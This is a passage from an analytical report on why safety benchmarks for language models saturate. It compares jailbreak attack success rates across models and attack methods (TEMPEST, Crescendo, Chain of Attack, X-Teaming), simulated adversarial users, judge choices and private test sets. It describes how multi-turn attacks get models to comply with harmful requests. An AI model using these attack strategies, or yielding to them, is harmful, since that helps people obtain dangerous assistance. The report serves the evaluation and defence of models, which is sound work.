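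The judging is another weak point. Cisco used the verdicts recorded in its dataset without rechecking them, and it does not report the mix of automated and human review. Readers therefore can't tell whether the judge made more mistakes on some models, or on longer conversations. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that published safety scores are not enough. None of this is likely to explain an 80-point difference between two models, but differences of a few points are not very reliable.

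Cisco also sorted the multi-turn attacks by strategy. Their success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Averaged over the models, the least successful strategy worked 20% of the time and the most successful 30%. Within each strategy, success rates against the weakest and strongest models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

### An old list under a new attack

A multi-turn attack can make an old public list of harmful behaviors informative again. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten models on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviors using TEMPEST, a program that runs several conversations in parallel, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. It could use up to six conversations per behavior, with up to five turns each.

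| Model | ASR per behavior |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Large 3 | 100% |
| GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 97% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |

The list clearly separates the bottom four models from the top six. The attack nearly always works on the top six, so for them the list is saturated at the other end of the scale. A weaker attack or a smaller budget might distinguish them better.

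Some of this vulnerability exists even without long conversations. Every successful attack on Mistral Large 3 took a single message, and attacks on Gemma 3 took 1.1 turns on average. The program had found disguises that these models did not resist. Young compared the results with single-turn figures from earlier papers on other models, so the study doesn't show how these ten models would score on direct requests.

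DeepSeek V3.1 judged the responses, wrote the attacks, and was also one of the ten models under test. On a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, 79% of the time, and it called responses harmful more often than Llama Guard 3 did. The rates may therefore be somewhat too high, although over-flagging alone would not produce a range from 42% to 100%.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, had an ASR 55 points lower than that of the standard Kimi K2. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its ASR by 45 points. Reasoning may help a model notice where a conversation is heading. But Young cites other work in which attacks aimed at the reasoning made models less safe, so the benefit probably depends on the attack.

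### How OpenAI changed its tests

OpenAI's earlier multi-turn tests judged one response within a fixed dialogue. In March 2026, it introduced simulated users, with whom the conversation changes in response to the model's replies. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes these new tests, which cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI calls the simulated users "realistic, yet adversarial" and says they helped in areas where earlier tests had become saturated. The table gives the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. The last row, for comparison, comes from the Production Benchmarks, which score only the final response.

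| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, simulated user | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm, Production Benchmarks | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |

A test with a simulated user can still be easy. GPT-5.2 Instant had a perfect score on mental health the first time OpenAI published the results. On self-harm, the new test ranks the three models in the same order as the old one, so simulating a user added little to the comparison. GPT-5.3 Instant also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on both tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users.

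Two days later, OpenAI also changed its jailbreak test, replacing StrongReject for GPT-5.4 Thinking with attackers that probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation. Its reasoning models had been scoring 0.985 or higher on StrongReject since 2025. The new test distinguished between recent models. Worst-case defender success rose sharply from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a little more from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

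For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI ran a static test of known jailbreaks and also plotted worst-case defender success against the attacker's budget. The judge graded responses by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use, so the result adds to the static test's evidence that Astra's robustness generalizes. But the attackers come from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so the results don't extend to other companies' models, as is also true of its private standard set.

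### Anthropic's simulated users

Anthropic uses simulated users to test for misuse as well as for user wellbeing. According to its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user, including the user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the model being tested behaves appropriately throughout.

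This scoring is stricter than OpenAI's, which counts messages. If 99% of a model's messages are acceptable, conversations have ten replies each, and failures are independent, about 90% of conversations will be free of failures. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real difference is likely smaller, but readers still can't compare the two companies' scores.

The child safety results show how much single-turn and multi-turn scores can differ. The first two results columns are for the model without a system prompt, and the last is for the model with the claude.ai system prompt. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are not available on claude.ai.

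| Model | Single-turn, harmless responses | Multi-turn, appropriate conversations | Multi-turn, with claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.94% | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.88% | 85% (±5) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% (±5) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) |

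The single-turn test is saturated for these models. Without a system prompt, the multi-turn scores are well below the ceiling but don't separate the models clearly, because most of the margins of error overlap. By the earlier definitions, this test has stagnated rather than saturated. With the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 4.6 scores 11 points below the other three, although it had the highest score without the prompt.

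A conversation can fail the multi-turn test without being harmful. Anthropic's experts read the transcripts from the test without a system prompt and found that most of the problems were responses that fell short of ideal behavior. The multi-turn test is longer, but it also counts more kinds of responses as failures, which may explain some of the drop from nearly 100% to about 88%.

The transcripts also show how much help a model gave before the last request, which single-turn tests can't measure. In cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 4.6 often helped step by step until the user asked for something clearly harmful, while Sonnet 5 tended to ask earlier what the work was for. Two models could both refuse the last request after giving very different amounts of help.

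### How budgets and judges change the score

Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviors to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from the attack itself. They varied the interaction budget and the judging rule. The larger budget used the settings from each attack's original paper, up to a total of 50 interactions. The smaller budget allowed every attack at most 10 interactions, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. For judging, they compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table gives the ASR per behavior for GPT-5.

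| Attack | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The same model looks very unsafe or fairly safe depending on the attack settings and judges. Chain of Attack succeeds on 81% of the behaviors with its original settings and judge, but on only 11% with the smaller budget and three judges. Crescendo moves from last place to second, mainly because the other attacks' success rates fall so much.

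Because the smaller budget cut interactions, retries and restarts together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The three-judge rule is probably also too strict. If each judge catches 80% of harmful responses and they err independently, all three will flag only about half of them. An attack that uses its own lenient judge to decide when to stop may also stop too early, so Foot-In-The-Door might have done better against the stricter rule if it had continued.

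### Cost and chance

Multi-turn tests take far more time and money than fixed lists. In the human study, the first attacker alone could spend up to 120 hours on the 240 behaviors for each defense. Li and colleagues also gave their attackers 240 hours in a separate experiment with 43 biology questions. Automated attackers are much cheaper. Young estimates a total of about $2,400 for all ten models, which is still far more than the dollar or less that a dozen attacks on StrongREJECT cost in 2024.

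Safer models cost more to test because the attacker stops as soon as it succeeds. Young's program needed 893 queries to get through the list with Mistral Large 3 and 24,456 with GPT-OSS 20B. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore have the least data on the safest models, which are the ones a saturated list fails to separate.

Chance also plays a larger part in multi-turn tests, because a small difference in one reply can change the rest of the conversation. The same attacker may therefore succeed in one run and fail in another. With 100 behaviors, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points even without this variation between runs, so the five-point gap between the two GPT-OSS models could easily be due to chance. Results for narrow categories are even less reliable. Cisco ran only five attacks per model in most of its categories, so a single success changes the score by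 20 points.

### Stronger attackers or weaker models

A newer test may report a higher ASR because the model has become less safe or because the attacker has improved. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack and ran it on 21 models. It beat both of its sources on 19 of them, in several cases by more than 20 points over Crescendo, even though the models and behaviors were the same. Using a better language model to write the attack may also raise ASR. Young cites a study in which attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was larger relative to its target, with a correlation of 0.51.

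Suppose a developer tests last year's model with last year's attacker and this year's model with this year's attacker. With these invented ASRs, the published rate goes from 20% to 30%:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacker | 20% | 10% |
| This year's attacker | 50% | 30% |

The new model is safer against both attackers, even though it seems to have become less safe. The developer has to fill in at least one more cell of the table to see this. OpenAI and Anthropic do so when they run older models through their newest tests, but it isn't always possible. When Anthropic revised its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance, it left out Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive.

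Testers could avoid the problem by keeping one attacker, with the same model, instructions and budget, for years. Scores would then be comparable over time, but developers could train against that attacker just as they can train on a fixed list. This may already have happened in the related field of prompt injection. OpenAI trained Astra using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses it to test whether users can override higher-priority instructions. Astra scored 99.99% on that test, which OpenAI now considers saturated.

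## Whether to retire, keep or report a saturated set differently

OpenAI has responded in three ways when its models saturated or nearly saturated a test. It stopped publishing its standard set of harmful requests. It still checks that new models withstand the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds of testing. And it continues to report HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, with a warning that the scores are no longer very informative about the leading models. A tester with a saturated list of harmful requests has the same options and can combine them.

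### Retiring the set

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stop using outdated benchmarks to evaluate current and future models. Developers have little reason to do this voluntarily, because an easy benchmark makes their models look good, and dropping it interrupts the leaderboard and complicates earlier claims. Yet readers may take a score of 99% on harmful requests as evidence that the model is safe in general.

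A saturated score can also hide large differences between models. FAR.AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked equally safe on direct requests, but it found universal jailbreaks only for Gemini.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation and the task having become irrelevant or effectively solved. Retiring benchmarks for these reasons works well for tests of capability, since nobody needs to keep checking that models can unscramble words. Refusal tests are different because some people still send blunt requests, and later training can undo refusal, so the next model might comply even if every current model refuses.

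For flaws such as contaminated or unbalanced items, San Joaquin and colleagues suggest *partial deprecation* rather than removing the benchmark. The maintainers fix the faulty part, give the benchmark a new version number and explain how to interpret the old results. Removing the near-duplicates from AdvBench, for example, would leave only about 58 behaviors, but that number would more accurately reflect how much evidence the list provides.

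Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide, while designing a benchmark, when they will revise or retire it. Setting this in advance makes it harder for a developer to drop a test just because a new model did badly on it.

### Keeping it to catch regressions

A saturated set is still useful for detecting regressions, even though it ranks models poorly. If a model normally fails almost none of the prompts, even a handful of new failures is a sign that something has changed.

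Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 0.2% of direct requests, and its developer investigates whenever a new version fails on at least five of 520. If nothing has changed and the results are independent, a false alarm occurs about 0.4% of the time. The chance of noticing a real change depends on its size:

| New failure rate | Expected failures on 520 requests | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
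| 0.5% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 1% | 5.2 | 60% |
| 2% | 10.4 | 98% |

The list would nearly always catch a tenfold rise in failures and catch a fivefold rise more than half the time, but would usually miss a rise to 0.5%. Near-duplicates make it less reliable than the table's figures imply, because one new weakness could produce twenty failures or none.

The HarmBench results for GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a regression on direct requests, which a developer who had kept only the well-known jailbreak templates would have missed.

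OpenAI applies the same idea to attacks. Its GPT-6 Astra card describes using *regression testing* to make sure that Astra withstands jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. If an old jailbreak works again, the company knows that an earlier fix has failed.

A model can pass such a check without being robust. A developer that has trained against the old jailbreaks should expect its next model to resist them, so a pass shows only that the earlier fixes still work. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming on Astra, which is the right complement. A failed check needs investigating, but the cause may be an error in the test. OpenAI had to correct Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

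A minimum check is therefore worth keeping, since it costs almost nothing to run. But developers should report it as a check the model passed, not as a measure of progress.

### Reporting it separately

HealthBench is an example of separate reporting. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a *noise ceiling*, the point at which the remaining differences between leading models are mostly noise. It reports all versions "for completeness" but recommends a newer one, HealthBench Professional, for measuring progress. The length-adjusted scores of the five models in the Astra card range from 55.8 to 58.3 on the original and from 51.8 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. Listing the scores side by side lets readers see that the newer version still separates the models, while the original barely does.

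Averaging saturated sets with a difficult one would obscure a decline on the difficult set. If four saturated sets all score 99% and the score on the difficult set falls from 80% to 60%, the average falls only from 95.2% to 91.2%.

Results with and without attacks need separate rows for the same reason. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, under standard use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

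The most useful addition would be item-level results, which show whether failures are scattered or concentrated in one kind of harm, and whether two models with the same score fail on the same requests. The HELM Safety audit depended on such data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every test run already produces these data, but that evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the averages.

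Benchmark papers often omit even basic statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of pass-or-fail outcomes.

Item-level results are harder to publish for harmful requests than for mathematics problems, because the responses may be dangerous and the prompts may end up in training data. A developer could instead publish an identification number, a category and a verdict for each request, without the text. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest as a held-out test. To show why openness helps, it notes that after someone discovered a loophole in SWE-bench,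 a coding benchmark, outsiders could use the public logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

Separate reporting lets a careful reader see what the highest number leaves out, which isn't possible with a single average or a discontinued test. It can't stop people from quoting the highest number.

### What a replacement costs

When a developer replaces a set, the old series of scores ends. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from previous cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless both appear in the same table. Readers therefore can't treat the published scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 as a trend.

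OpenAI tests older models on the new set, which restores some of the comparison. But it uses the latest versions of those models, which may behave differently from the original releases. Retesting is also possible only while the older models remain available.

Publishing both sets for a while helps readers understand the change. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported its standard set and the harder Production Benchmarks together before phasing out the standard set. But the overlap doesn't let readers convert scores from one set to the other. If ten models all score 99% on the old set and anywhere from 70% to 95% on the new one, no formula can predict the new score from the old. The overlap shows only that the new set can detect something the old set had stopped measuring.

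Outsiders also lose the ability to check the results when a developer moves from a public list to a more informative private one. Anyone can run AdvBench on any model they have access to, but the Production Benchmarks resemble real users' conversations, and OpenAI keeps them private. Other researchers can't rerun them, look for bad items or use them to test a competitor's model.

Publishing the new set would solve this problem but create another, because developers could then train on it.

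### Public and private items

MLCommons's AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. MLCommons designed the two halves to be statistically equivalent in the hazards they cover. Developers can use the practice prompts for their own testing, while MLCommons runs the official test itself and keeps those prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

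This design allows a check for contamination that a single public list does not. If a model does much better on the practice half than on the official half, its developer may have trained on the practice prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each half and a safe-response rate of about 99%, even a gap of 0.3 points would be larger than chance normally produces. The check wouldn't detect training on the official prompts, or on close copies that help equally with both halves.

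Prompts are difficult to keep private. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone testing a commercial model has to send it the full prompt, which the company may log. A private set may therefore be less private after its first use.

In an August 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind and its partners tried to remove this risk by running a Gemini model in a secure computing environment where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used AILuminate prompts that nobody had used before. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot used a small model,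 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it shows that the method works but not yet that developers will accept it for their most valuable models.

Keeping a test private also makes it harder to trust, because outsiders cannot judge the quality of items they cannot see. An organization that both writes a private test and sells services to developers has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so, as the College Board does for the SAT, the American university admissions test.

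This seems the best compromise for harmful requests, although it addresses contamination more than saturation. Models can still easily refuse an obviously harmful request that has been kept private, and Akhtar and colleagues found that the few private benchmarks in their study were about as saturated as the public ones.

Standards bodies offer little guidance specific to refusal tests. NIST asked for comments on draft advice for automated benchmarks in early 2026, acknowledging in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) explicitly leaves out refusal testing. NIST has also started an evaluation program with test data that developers can't see, but it begins with vision-language models and subjects such as genomics, according to PYMNTS's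 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### Why research on attacks still uses the old lists

Researchers who study jailbreaks continued to use AdvBench and HarmBench throughout 2026, often with good reason. They want to compare attacks or defenses, and the difficulty comes from the attack, so the behaviors only have to supply goals that a model should reject. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes using such datasets for this purpose.

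A benchmark is more useful for testing attacks when models refuse every direct request, because researchers can then credit any success to the attack. GuidedBench, a newer collection that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* discusses, keeps only the goals from older benchmarks that modern models refuse when asked directly.

A set that is saturated for direct requests can still clearly distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt at each of the 520 AdvBench behaviors. Attack success rates ranged from 1.2% to 77.2%. They trained the most successful attack on 80% of the same behaviors, which could have inflated its score, but it also reached 70.6% on 159 HarmBench behaviors outside its training data.

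Old target models are a bigger problem. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) tests its attack on five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Baichuan 2 from 2023. *SoK* (2026) shows why such results may not carry over to newer models. Against older Qwen and Mistral models, one attack succeeded on 96% and 91% of HarmBench behaviors, and another on 82% and 85%. Against o1-mini and Claude 3.7, which are newer but also old by late 2026, the first attack never succeeded, while the second still worked 68.5% and 79.5% of the time. A researcher with only the older models would have wrongly concluded that the first attack was more dangerous.

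An older model can be a sensible target for studying how attacks work. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) concentrates on Llama 2 13B because its baseline attack success rate was 14%, which left room to see changes in either direction, while several of the other models were already above 80%. The results may help explain jailbreaks, but they are poor evidence of how often one would succeed today.

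*Break Me If You Can* (2026) includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 among its eleven targets, so its AdvBench results are more relevant to current products than results from older models.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six known jailbreaks to every AdvBench request, turning 520 prompts into 3,120. This tests more attacks but adds no new behaviors. Researchers should therefore not treat the 3,120 prompts as independent when calculating the margin of error, because that would make the result look too precise.

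The old lists are least useful when a paper sends their requests directly to a leading model and presents the refusals as evidence of robustness, because the test has no attack to make it difficult.

Retiring a benchmark need not end its sound uses. San Joaquin and colleagues would allow continued use of a deprecated benchmark for research and archiving. AdvBench could be left out of comparisons of leading models but remain available to people who study attacks.

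### How to report a score of 99.8%

Suppose a developer tests a model, M, on a public list of 520 direct requests, and the judge finds one harmful response. The table shows a more useful report than an announcement that M is "99.8% safe". The model and all the results are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model M, September version; no system prompt; temperature zero; external filters off |
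| Requests | 520 direct requests in English, list version 1.0, public since 2023 |
| Attack and attempts | No attack; one attempt per request |
| Judge | A named classifier; people reviewed the flagged response and 100 of the others |
| Result | 519 of 520 responses safe (99.8%; 95% interval 98.9% to just under 100%) |
| Item-level results | Verdict for each request, by number and category; the one failure concerned fraud |
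| Earlier models, retested | 518, 519 and 520 safe responses |
| Harmless requests | 240 of 250 answered (96.0%; interval 92.8% to 98.1%) |
| Adaptive multi-turn attack | M withstood all ten attempts on 71 of 100 new behaviors (71%; interval 61% to 80%) |

The interval assumes that the requests are independent, so the report should also mention any near-duplicates. Two extra failures would move a model from first place to last among the retested models, so the list is saturated. The developer can say that M passed its minimum check on blunt requests, but not that M is safer than the earlier models.

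The 71% should stay on its own line. Averaging it with 99.8% would give about 85%, which describes neither test.

If the next version of M gave 505 safe responses out of 520, its score would be 97.1%. That might still look excellent in an announcement, but 15 failures instead of one would be a clear regression. The developer could use the item-level results to decide where to start investigating.
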